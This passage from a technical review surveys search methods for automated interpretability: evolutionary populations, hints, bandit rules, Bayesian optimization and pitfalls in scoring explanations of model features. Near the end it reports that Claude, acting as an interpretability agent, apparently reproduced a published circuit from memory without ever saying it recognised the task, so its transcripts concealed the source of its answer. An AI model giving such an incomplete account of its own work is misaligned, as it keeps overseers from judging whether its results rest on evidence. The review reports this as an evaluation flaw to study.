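| Two proposers | 5 | 4 | 0 | 64% | 1.3 | 4.17 |
| MCCE | 5 | 0 | 3 | 66% | 1.7 | 4.29 |

Of the 65 runs with a remedy, 48 (73.8%) still showed at least limited support for harmful narrowing, and 35 (53.8%) showed strong support. Without a remedy, the rates were 95% and 80%, so the extra variation seems to have helped. But it rarely led to an excellent result. Of the 17 runs without even limited support for harmful narrowing, only nine scored 4.3 or more. Only four of the 65 runs scored above 4.6, close to the reference of 4.70.

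The benefits also varied by model. A higher temperature raised GPT-5.4's average from 4.05 to 4.20, left DeepSeek's at 4.00 and lowered Qwen's from 4.09 to 4.05. The GPT-5.4 runs varied so much that one or two lucky runs could explain the gain. The two-proposer search, which paired GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 4.17, compared with 4.19 for GPT-4o alone.

Web search left the most scaffolds at the end and reduced strong support more than any other remedy that used the same four models. It brings in information that the proposer might not otherwise use. Web search may help less with explanations of model internals, because the web is unlikely to describe a newly found feature.

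Selection explains much of the disappointing result. Two proposers more than doubled the share of new molecules, but the final set was even more concentrated than before. In an explanation search, a higher temperature would likewise produce more first wordings from unfamiliar families, but they would face the same entry barrier.

### Exploring and refining in separate populations

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, changed how candidates are selected as well as how they are proposed. Their system, EvoDiverse, keeps a "cold" population, where selection strongly favours high scores, and a "hot" one, where it favours them less. In both, the chance of selecting a candidate is proportional to exp(β × score), with a smaller β in the hot population. Suppose β is 50 in the cold population and 5 in the hot one. In the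 cold population, a word explanation scoring 0.90 is then 148 times as likely to be selected as a context explanation scoring 0.80, but in the hot population it is only 1.6 times as likely.

The two populations occasionally swap candidates. Simply copying candidates across could let cold candidates take over the hot population, as with the islands described earlier, and the cold population would soon discard most hot candidates. EvoDiverse instead picks one candidate from each and exchanges them with this probability:

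chance of a swap = min(1, exp(c × (hot score − cold score)))

The program adjusts c during the run so that it accepts roughly 30% to 50% of proposed swaps. In a proposed swap, a hot candidate that scores higher than the cold one always moves to the cold population. If the program accepts 40% of swaps when the hot candidate scores 0.10 lower, it accepts only 16% when the hot candidate scores 0.20 lower. The context explanation can therefore stay in the hot population while the search improves it, and once it reaches 0.95, the program will accept any proposed swap between it and a word explanation.

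Wang and colleagues compared this system with three alternatives in searches for molecules that block one of two proteins, JNK3 or GSK3β. Each search could score up to 10,000 molecules. The table gives the average score of the ten best molecules, chosen with a rule that takes diversity into account. Values in the "whole run" columns are also higher when a search reaches high scores early.

| Search | JNK3, whole run | JNK3, end | GSK3β, whole run | GSK3β, end |
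|---|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| One population, higher temperature | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Two separate populations | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| EvoDiverse | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Raising the temperature alone made every result worse. EvoDiverse was faster than the other searches and ended the JNK3 task with about 90 diverse molecules, compared with about 50 for one population. Two populations that never exchanged anything reached final scores nearly as good as EvoDiverse's on JNK3 and slightly better on GSK3β, so independent runs may provide much of the benefit.

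The populations did need to exchange candidates on the task of packing 26 circles into a square. EvoDiverse reached a total radius of 2.546, compared with 2.499 for one population. Two separate populations had almost as much variety as EvoDiverse but reached only 2.411, the worst result. Two populations with frequent, uncontrolled migration had the least variety and reached 2.425. EvoDiverse used 1,000 evaluations and still fell well short of the 2.636 that *optimize_anything* reached in 63, so these results may not carry over to stronger systems.

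EvoDiverse also did best at finding equations from data. In biology, for example, its best equations had an average accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.10 for a hotter single population and 0.10 for separate populations. The differences in variety were small, at most 0.035 on the embedding measure that Wang and colleagues used. The molecule experiments also gave the hot population a prompt asking for new structures, so they don't show how much the tolerant selection contributed by itself.

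Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using two populations divides the budget. An explanation search with 50 tests would have only 25 for each population, so the method is better suited to long searches.

### Hints about a better direction

If a search fails because its proposer never comes up with the right family, naming that family should fix it. Ran and colleagues tested this by describing the idea behind the best known solutions without revealing any solution. For molecules, the hint was to use small molecules built around a particular kind of ring and chemical bond. For the residence-hall network, it was to combine nodes with different roles.

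| Model | Molecules, no hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start | Change in network error, hint after 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 | +4% |
| DeepSeek | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 | −33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 | −27% |
| Qwen | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 | −53% |

The molecule hint described earlier helped DeepSeek whether it came early or late, which is the clearest evidence that a better idea can free a stalled search. Qwen did slightly worse with that hint, regardless of timing. On the network, however, Qwen gained the most from a hint and Claude gained nothing. The network results varied widely between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Qwen's written summaries also showed no clear sign of the hint, so it is hard to tell how the hint helped, if it did.

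For graphics code, Ran and colleagues compared three kinds of hint. The first was the general warning mentioned earlier, to try a fundamentally different approach. The second named the expert's strategy, and the third also outlined how to implement it. They gave the hints either from the start or once a search had narrowed, and compared each run with a matching run without a hint. "Faster" and "slower" refer only to changes of more than about 5%.

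| Timing | Hint | Runs | Faster | Slower | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | General warning | 48 | 28 | 12 | 1.17 |
| From the start | Named strategy | 46 | 14 | 21 | 0.83 |
| From the start | Strategy and outline | 46 | 20 | 15 | 1.07 |
| After narrowing | General warning | 41 | 12 | 10 | 1.11 |
| After narrowing | Named strategy | 41 | 13 | 9 | 1.01 |
| After narrowing | Strategy and outline | 41 | 16 | 8 | 0.99 |

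The averages are geometric means, so a value above 1 indicates faster code overall. By this measure, the general warning did best at both times. After narrowing, however, the outline improved more runs than the warning did (16 versus 12). A few large losses probably explain why the outline's average is still below 1.

Naming the expert's strategy from the start made the code slower on average. Ran and colleagues found that such hints could lead a model to adopt the strategy without producing a fast program.

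Someone explaining a real feature doesn't know which family is best, so the general warning is the easiest of these hints to use. For the invented feature, the warning could be "If these explanations all depend on the same phrase, propose one that doesn't." The prompt could also ask for explanations from several named families, as suggested earlier, but the search may still dismiss the right family if it tries each only once.

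### Follow-up tests for a new family

A new family of explanations needs several guaranteed revisions before the search can drop it. Suppose a context explanation has just entered the invented feature's history, and each revision has a one-in-five chance of finding the wording that scores 0.95. Under the earlier assumptions, a top-k search has only a 22% chance of revising a new lowest-scoring entry before dropping it, so its chance of finding the better wording before dropping the family is about 5%. If the program guarantees five revisions, the chance is 67%, and with ten it is 89%.

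The program can apply this rule to any family whose first wording passes a low minimum score. During the protected tests, new wordings compete only within their own family. Afterwards, the program compares the best explanation from each family. Protecting three new families for five tests each would use 15 of the 50 tests left in the invented search, with no gain if the word family was already right.

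A softer version changes only how often the search revises each candidate. ShinkaEvolve weights a program by its score and divides the weight by one plus the number of revisions it has already had:

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × (score − median score))) × 1/(1 + number of revisions)

With λ set to 10 and a median score of 0.85, a context explanation that scores 0.80 and has never been revised is six times as likely to be chosen as a word explanation that scores 0.90 and has been revised nine times. If both have been revised nine times, the word explanation is more likely to be chosen. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that always revising the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while this weighting kept producing improvements. The weighting only helps candidates still in the population, so an explanation search also needs to keep new families from being dropped immediately.

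The follow-up tests must also stay within the new family, because a revision can switch families, as it can under crowding. The proposer is less likely to switch back to "so far" if it is shown only the context explanations during these tests.

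## Choosing which explanation to test next

The remedies described so far rank explanations that already have scores, or reserve tests for new families. Bayesian optimization instead predicts an explanation's score before testing it and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. An acquisition function then combines the predicted score and its uncertainty to rank the candidates for testing. The choice of acquisition function can determine whether the next test refines the leading explanation or explores alternatives, even when the predictions are the same.

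### Predicting a score before the test

The predictions come from a surrogate model, a statistical model of the scores collected so far that takes little compute to run. The program uses the acquisition function to pick a candidate, tests it, adds its score to the record and updates the surrogate. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) traces the method to work by Mockus and by Jones, and describes it as a way to search when each evaluation is resource-intensive. In an explanation search, scoring is the resource-intensive step.

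The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates get similar scores. Suppose the program has tested one explanation, which scored y, and the test has no noise. The prediction for another explanation is then:

predicted score = m + r × (y − m)

standard deviation = s × √(1 − r²)

Here m and s are the program's estimates of the average and standard deviation before any test. The correlation r is close to 1 for two very similar explanations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The program usually calculates r from the distance between their embeddings.

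Suppose m is 0.65, s is 0.125, and a word explanation of the invented feature has scored 0.80. For a rewording with r = 0.997, the surrogate predicts 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01. For an explanation from a new family with r = 0.2, it predicts 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### Two candidates under five rules

The best score so far is 0.80, and the program can run only one more test. The table shows each rule's result for the two candidates.

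| Rule | Rewording | New family | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: predicted score | 0.80 | 0.68 | Rewording |
| Probability of improvement: chance of beating 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | Rewording |
| Expected improvement: average gain over 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.010 | New family |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Rewording |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 | New family |
| Thompson sampling: chance of being picked | 0.84 | 0.16 | Varies |

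Expected improvement counts a result below the best score as a gain of zero and averages over all possible results. For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

expected improvement = σ × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)], where z = (μ − best score)/σ

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. For the rewording, z is 0 and the result is 0.01 × 0.399 = 0.004. For the new family, z is −1 and the result is 0.12 × (0.242 − 0.159) = 0.010.

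Probability of improvement favors the rewording instead, because it counts a gain of 0.001 the same as a gain of 0.10. The rewording beats 0.80 half the time, but its average gain when it does is only 0.008. The new family beats 0.80 less often, but with an average gain of 0.063. If the program counts only gains of at least 0.02, the probabilities become 0.02 for the rewording and 0.12 for the new family, so the rule selects the new family.

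The upper confidence bound, μ + β × σ, is an optimistic estimate of the score. A larger β makes it more optimistic, and here the choice changes when β is about 1.1. Thompson sampling has no such constant and instead draws one random score from each prediction, then tests the candidate with the highest score. The new family has the highest score in about one draw in six, so it has an 82% chance of being tested at least once in the next ten tests if the predictions stay the same.

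All of these rules except the greedy one depend on the surrogate's standard deviations. If the surrogate gave the new family a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.12, the new family's expected improvement would fall to 0.0001, below that of the rewording. The standard deviations should also describe only the uncertainty about an explanation's true score. A test on 100 passages adds noise of about 0.04, and a program that includes this noise in the standard deviations computes an expected improvement of 0.016 for the rewording and 0.012 for the new family.

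A language model is a doubtful source for these numbers. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) notes that OPRO and similar methods keep no explicit surrogate, and cites many studies that found language models' stated uncertainties poorly calibrated. It also cites a comparison in which classical optimizers, including CMA-ES, tuned a language model better than optimizers that relied only on another language model. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in work on molecules, language models helped mainly by supplying embeddings to a Gaussian process.

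### Families as bandit arms

A program can also choose between whole families of explanations, using only the scores it has already collected. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine is an arm, and here each family is an arm. A common rule gives every family a bonus that shrinks as the search tests it:

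value of family f = average score of f + c × √(ln n / n_f)

The family has had n_f tests out of n in total. Suppose the search on the invented feature has made 25 tests.

| Family | Tests | Average score | Value at c = 0.1 | Value at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Context | 4 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Output | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

At c = 0.1 the program refines the word family, and at c = 0.2 it tries the output family. No value of c makes it choose the context family next, although that family contains the best explanation. If c is 0.2, the output family scores 0.55 again, and the averages don't change, the program runs the next ten tests on the word family before it tests the context family.

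UCB1, the standard version of the rule, sets c to about 1.41 for scores between 0 and 1. That would send about the next 20 tests to the context and output families. The right value of c depends on how far apart the averages are. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses c = 0.5 in a controller that chooses how an agent draws lessons from its memory. In a worked example, the options' averages range from 0.10 to 0.65 after costs, and the controller picks the option with the highest average. For the invented feature, whose averages are closer together, c = 0.5 would favour the output family by a wide margin.

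Thompson sampling avoids this tuning, which is one reason Li and colleagues made it the default for choosing directions in APEX. Their version draws from a normal distribution around each arm's average, with a standard deviation of √(variance of its scores / number of tests). If individual scores vary by 0.10 within each family, the context family draws a higher number than the word family only about 1.4% of the time, and the output family about 0.7%. The word family would therefore get about 98% of the tests at first. Variance can't be measured from a single test, so the program has to assume a value for any family tested only once.

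The theoretical case for these rules concerns regret, the total score lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, constructed a case in which always choosing the arm with the best average produces regret proportional to the number of rounds, because an unlucky early result can permanently rule out the better arm. Similarly, a family that leaves a top-k history may never return. With an uncertainty bonus, regret over T rounds grows much more slowly, at most in proportion to √T × log T. *LLINBO* (2025) describes the usual guarantees for acquisition functions as asymptotic. Such guarantees concern results in the long run and provide little assurance about a search with 50 tests.

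### Why a family's average can mislead

Regret adds up the results of every test, but an explanation search keeps only the best one. Suppose word explanations have an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and context explanations have an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best score from five tests is 0.823 for word explanations and 0.816 for context explanations. With ten tests, it is 0.831 for word explanations and 0.854 for context explanations, and with 20 tests, 0.837 and 0.887. A rule based on averages would eventually test mostly word explanations, even though context explanations have the higher expected best score with ten or more tests.

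The max k-armed bandit is the version of the problem that rewards the single best result. It favours families of explanations whose scores vary widely. This is a weakness when tests are noisy, because noise also widens the variation and raises the best score.

The standard bandit guarantees also assume that an arm's reward distribution stays the same. Families of explanations violate this assumption because refinement improves their scores. The context family's four tests could have scored 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, in that order. Their average is 0.68, and the formula would give the same value if the scores had come in the reverse order. If the scores kept rising at this rate, the sixth test would score above 0.80, but the average would still include the low scores of the first wordings.

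In the graphics-code runs, the first programs from the expert's method were usually slow, so a rule based on early averages would have given the method few tests when it needed them.

The formula could use the family's best score plus its recent rate of improvement instead of the average. With four tests, though, a rise of 0.04 per test is no larger than the noise on a single score. It is safer to guarantee each new family several revisions before applying the formula, as suggested earlier, because this doesn't require estimating a trend from so few scores.

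### Letting the formula choose the history

Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, used an acquisition function to decide which past attempts a language model sees. Their method, Bayesian OPRO, works as follows:

1. The program computes an embedding of every past attempt.
2. A Gaussian process learns to predict scores from the embeddings.
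3. The acquisition function picks a promising point in the embedding space, which need not match any existing attempt.
4. The program finds the k past attempts closest to that point and puts them in the prompt.
5. The language model writes a batch of new attempts, and the program scores them and updates the surrogate.

Ordinary OPRO puts the k best attempts in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues use a word-guessing game to illustrate how Bayesian OPRO differs. The hidden word is "wordsmith", and the earlier guesses, with their scores, are "word" (0.70), "sentence" (0.65), "lock" (0.50) and "metal" (0.49). With k = 2, ordinary OPRO shows the model "word" and "sentence". Bayesian OPRO might show "lock" and "metal", which could lead the model to "locksmith" and then to "wordsmith".

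One experiment compared Bayesian OPRO with the same system using a prompt built from the k best attempts. This is close to a direct test of a top-k history, because the rest of the loop stayed the same. On 50 word-guessing problems with up to 1,000 guesses each, every version of Bayesian OPRO found the hidden word at least ten percentage points more often than the top-k version. The top-k version improved quickly and then stopped, while Bayesian OPRO kept improving.

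Using an acquisition function mattered more than which one it was. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the upper confidence bound found 76.7% of the words, Thompson sampling 73.3% and a form of expected improvement 66.7%. By comparison, sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt found 14%.

The advantage was small in designing molecules for 58 proteins. The top-k version also produced strings about 40% longer and 17% more invalid molecules, and it finished only 12 of the 58 searches in the two days Bayesian OPRO took to finish all of them.

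On 130 hard puzzles that required writing a program, Bayesian OPRO did worse than both the top-k version and repeated sampling. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings. Two programs that differ in one comparison sign have nearly identical embeddings but can get very different scores, so the surrogate predicted scores poorly. But on puzzles where the starting attempts scored badly, the top-k version did worse than Bayesian OPRO and even worse than a prompt with randomly chosen past attempts.

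Word guessing suits a surrogate built on text embeddings unusually well, since the game's score is itself a similarity between embeddings. Explanations are probably closer to programs, because their scores are also sensitive to wording. Such a surrogate could therefore be far too confident about the score of a reworded explanation. Comparing what explanations predict would be more reliable, but it requires running the scorer, which the surrogate is meant to make less necessary. A compromise is to run the scorer on a few passages first and give the surrogate those predictions.

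Agarwal and colleagues also found that removing the numerical scores from the prompt modestly improved results for every method they compared. Anyone running an explanation search can try this without building a surrogate.

### Asking a language model to set the balance

A language model could also serve as the acquisition function. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026) divides the work between two agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. A strategy agent reads the record and sets four weights that add up to 1. The weights favour unexplored regions, an even spread of candidates, candidates close to the best so far, and candidates that help show how the inputs affect the score. A generation agent then proposes a candidate that fits the weights.

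Each search had 30 evaluations. On the Rosenbrock function, a test problem whose best point lies along a narrow curved valley, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound made steady progress, and both language-model methods did worse. The strategy agent treated slow but correct progress as stagnation and shifted its weights towards exploration. When tuning a machine-learning model, the two-agent system was competitive with the formulas and beat them in some runs. On a task with a simulated robot that pushes objects, it beat a single agent doing both jobs and did nearly as well as the formulas.

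Almasi and colleagues report these results mainly as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. An explanation search could copy the division of labour, because the weights show when the search was exploring. But an agent that explores whenever progress slows may abandon a context explanation halfway through refining it.

### Do language models explore in simple tests?

Several studies have given language models bandit problems to see whether they explore without a formula. In a test by Choi and colleagues, a model chose 50 times per run between two helpers, one that answered correctly 60% of the time and one that did so 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs. In most runs the model chose the same helper almost every time, and in many it was the worse one. Choosing by the upper confidence bound favoured the better helper more consistently.

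Fifty rounds are too few to reliably identify the better helper. Even with 25 tries each, the better one would come out ahead only about three-quarters of the time. Ending on the worse helper is therefore partly bad luck, but bad luck doesn't explain why agents commit within the first few rounds. In their larger experiments, Choi and colleagues also told the agents to balance exploration and exploitation, which often worked less well than choosing at random.

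*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured how often a search got stuck over 500 rounds. The table shows the share of runs that never chose the best arm in the second half.

| Method | Never chose the best arm in the second half | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 1.1% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 25.7 |
| Greedy choice | 46.5% | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
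| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |

At ordinary temperatures, this small model did worse than a greedy formula. At a temperature of 1.5, it avoided getting stuck but gave more invalid answers and did not exploit the best arm consistently. DORA prompts the model for several different actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns it, and picks one at random, increasingly favouring the highest-scoring action as the run continues.

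Newer models can explore well when nothing in the prompt suggests an answer. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models three-armed bandit problems and changed only the arms' names. The table shows regret in a farming scenario, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). In the last two columns, the arms are called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".

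| Model | Random names | Names match the rewards | Top and bottom names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Gemini and Qwen matched UCB1 when the names were random. Qwen and OLMo did badly when the names were misleading, even though the rewards had no noise and trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. Gemini was not misled by the ranks, but its regret reached 0.56 on a clothing task where its general knowledge favored the wrong item. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

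Explanations always have meanings, unlike random names, so a proposer that finds phrase explanations more plausible than context explanations may keep choosing them for that reason. When models chose between named arms, warning them about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try more arms, but usually raised regret when the names were helpful.

Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, although the effect was inconsistent for Gemini. An explanation search could show a score of 0.80 as −0.20, its distance from a perfect score, which might encourage the proposer to try other families.

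The models in these tests are small or more than a year old, and stronger ones may explore better. Still, a formula can choose the family with almost no computation, and the language model can then write the explanation, which the formula can't do.

### Choosing an experiment that separates two families

An agent that can write its own test sentences can choose which experiment to run as well as which explanation to score. The best experiment is often one for which its leading explanations predict different results.

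Take the sentence "With two weeks gone, the crew has laid half the track." The word account predicts that the invented feature stays silent, and the context account predicts that it fires. Suppose the two accounts are equally likely, and whichever is correct predicts the feature's behaviour 90% of the time. The expected information from running the sentence is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the correct account were known:

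expected information = H(chance of firing) − H(0.9), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The chance of firing is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. If the feature fires, the probability of the context account rises from 50% to 90%. If it fires again on a second sentence of the same kind, and the two results are independent, the probability rises to 98.8%.

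Both accounts predict firing on "We have raised 4,000 dollars so far this year", so testing that sentence can't help us tell which is right. The planned test of the spam-detecting circuit described earlier had the same flaw. Ordinary detection scoring is also inefficient for separating the two families, because their best explanations agree on 85 of the 100 passages.

An experiment is still useful when one account is already more likely than the other. If the word account starts at 80%, testing the sentence about the track provides 0.36 bits of information on average. Firing would raise the context account from 20% to 69%, while silence would raise the word account to 97%.

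The agent should also run a sentence that reverses the predictions, such as "The nearest shop is so far away". If the feature fires on both sentences, neither account is complete, and the agent needs another explanation. These calculations compare only the accounts the agent already has. Testing the output account still requires an intervention.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models choose evidence separately from how well they interpret it. One of four buttons turned red 90% of the time, and the other three each did so half the time. A player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People averaged about 61%, and the best language models did about as well.

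Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but it reduced their losses from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0. Several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people, but every model chose evidence less well than people did, significantly so for all but one. An interpretability agent may have the same weakness. The program could prompt it for ten candidate sentences and each explanation's predictions for them, then calculate which sentence is most informative.

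### PiEvo and its blind spot

PiEvo, one of the systems in the molecule tests described earlier, combines expected scores and expected information in a single rule. Pu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*, describe it as Bayesian optimization over principles, which correspond to families of explanations. The program keeps a probability for each principle and a separate Gaussian process to predict what would happen if that principle were true. It tests the candidate with the lowest value of:

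(expected loss in score)² / expected information about which principle is true

Suppose a rewording would probably score 0.02 below the best attainable score and provide 0.005 bits of information, while an explanation from a new family would probably score 0.12 below it and provide 0.4 bits. The squared shortfall divided by the information is 0.080 for the rewording and 0.036 for the new family. The program tests the new family because its ratio is lower, which happens only when the expected information is large enough to offset the larger shortfall.

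Using Qwen3-32B and 24 tests per search, PiEvo averaged 90.8% of a reference score over four scientific tasks. An earlier system with fixed principles averaged 70.0%, and ordinary Bayesian optimization averaged 63.5%. Much of the lead comes from one molecule task, where PiEvo reached 149% of the reference. On the other three tasks, it averaged 71.4%, compared with 61.3% for the system with fixed principles.

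PiEvo adds principles when results surprise it. For each test, it calculates:

anomaly score = 1 − exp(−|result − prediction| / combined standard deviation)

The combined standard deviation includes the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise in the test. If the anomaly scores pass a threshold, a language model proposes a new principle to explain the surprising results.

PiEvo's rule responds to prediction errors, so it can miss a search that has stopped improving if the poor results were predictable. Suppose PiEvo predicts 0.80 for another rewording of "so far", with a combined standard deviation of 0.05, and the rewording scores 0.79. The anomaly score is only 0.18, which doesn't prompt a new principle, even though a context explanation could reach 0.95. A result of 0.60 would give an anomaly score of 0.98.

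Ran and colleagues found this pattern in PiEvo's molecule runs. After the required warm-up, PiEvo generated or updated principles an average of 3.8 times in the first 1,000 attempts but only once in the last 1,000. The run that kept building large rings stopped improving after 1,295 of its 5,000 tests, with a score of 3.90, compared with the reference of 4.70. By the end of the runs, PiEvo assigned almost all of its probability to a single principle. Assuming more noise kept the probability more spread out early on, but the average best score was about the same, at 4.07 compared with 4.10. Some rounds also had too few scored candidates to trigger a revision.

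A program could request a new family whenever the best score has stayed flat for a set number of tests, even if every result matched its prediction. The Rosenbrock runs show that reacting to slow progress this way is risky, so the search should keep its current family alongside the new one.

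## Scoring, stopping and reporting

Niching, novelty search and acquisition functions change which explanations a search tests, but not how it scores them. If the scoring method gives higher scores to the wrong family of explanations, a search that explores well will find the right explanation, score it too low and discard it.

Suppose the scorer for the invented feature applies "fires on 'so far'" perfectly but misapplies the best context explanation on 15% of passages, because it is harder to judge whether a text sums up progress than to find a phrase. If these mistakes are unrelated to the explanation's own errors, its score falls from 0.95 to:

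0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

The best word explanation still scores 0.90 and ranks first. The order would reverse even if the scorer misapplied the context explanation on only 6% of passages. More exploration can't fix this, because the scorer also underrates every new wording of the context explanation. The check for a gap described earlier would miss the problem too if the reference score came from the same scorer. A researcher can measure how much the scorer underrates the context explanation by having a person or a stronger model apply both explanations to a small sample of passages.

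### Features that stay silent on matching text

Detection uses passages where the feature fired and passages where it didn't. Inactive passages chosen at random rarely relate to the explanation, so the test can miss text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature. Suppose a feature fires on half of all passages about watermelons, which make up 0.2% of the text. The explanation "fires on watermelons" correctly classifies every active passage. Only about one inactive passage in 1,000 mentions watermelons, so a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including one. The explanation will usually score 1.00, even though the feature doesn't fire on half of the passages that fit it.

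Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. The prompt contained no explanation of the feature, so a poor explanation couldn't make a good feature look unreliable. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

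In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that need a long context, so the problem may be more common or less common among those.

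Only about 6% of the high-scoring features fired on half or fewer of the texts, but the test needs just ten generated texts and can run before a search begins. If the feature does not fire on many of them, the program can add those texts to the inactive passages, where they work like the close negatives described earlier. An explanation that is too broad then scores lower. If no narrower explanation does better, the feature may not follow any rule that can be stated in one sentence.

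### Cue words that pass for reasoning

Some researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", which could explain a difference in activation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) took the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text.

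Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became measurably more active. The researchers inserted the words in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest result, which makes an effect easier to find. They also counted small effects.

For 248 of the features that didn't respond, a language model proposed what each feature detects and tried to prove that the feature doesn't detect reasoning. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and it reworded real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, though, and a few counterexamples show only that a feature tracks reasoning imperfectly, not how often it fails on ordinary text.

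Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features to respond to cue words. Suppose reasoning text produces a cue of size 1 in one direction, and a component of size 1 that varies with the phrasing and is spread over 100 other directions, at about 0.1 in each. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty shrinks every value by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps 80% of its size, and by their bound the varying component keeps at most about 5% of its squared size. This model simplifies how autoencoders train, but it shows how a feature could respond to a cue even when the network also represents the reasoning.

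The explanations "fires on step-by-step reasoning" and "fires on 'wait'" would both score well on ordinary passages, because the word and the reasoning occur together. A researcher who hopes to find reasoning may then keep the more ambitious explanation. This is the opposite of the error in the invented example, where the simpler explanation scored higher. Inserting "wait" into unrelated text is a quick way to compare the two explanations.

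### Agreement with published explanations

Another way to score an explanation is to check whether it matches one that experts have published. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits, with GPT-5 judging the matches. Their agent averaged 14.2 tool calls for each part of a circuit, but it matched the experts about as often as a system that read a fixed set of results once.

Some of this agreement may come from memory, since Claude could recite one of the circuits. It never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed the problem. On another task, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments.

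The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to test how much it relied on evidence. Performance barely changed until the shuffled results had a weight of more than 70%, then dropped sharply. This drop means that memory alone can't explain the agreement. At lower noise levels, the agent may have remembered the answer or still been able to see the pattern.

As an alternative that needs no published answer, Haklay and colleagues propose the weight-swapping test described earlier. It applies to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and measures how much each swap changes the model's predictions:

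distance between two heads = ½ × (change after swapping where they look + change after swapping what they pass on)

In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its own group and far from those in the nearest other group. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.3 to the nearest other group, it scores (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3 = 0.33. The agent's groups scored between random and expert ones. On four of five tasks, scores were also higher when the groups agreed more with the experts', with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74, but on the fifth they hardly rose with agreement.

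This test measures only whether the groups are right, not whether their descriptions are, so a group of heads that copy names would get the same score if it were labeled as handling punctuation. The method can therefore support an explanation of a circuit but can't replace a test of the explanation itself.

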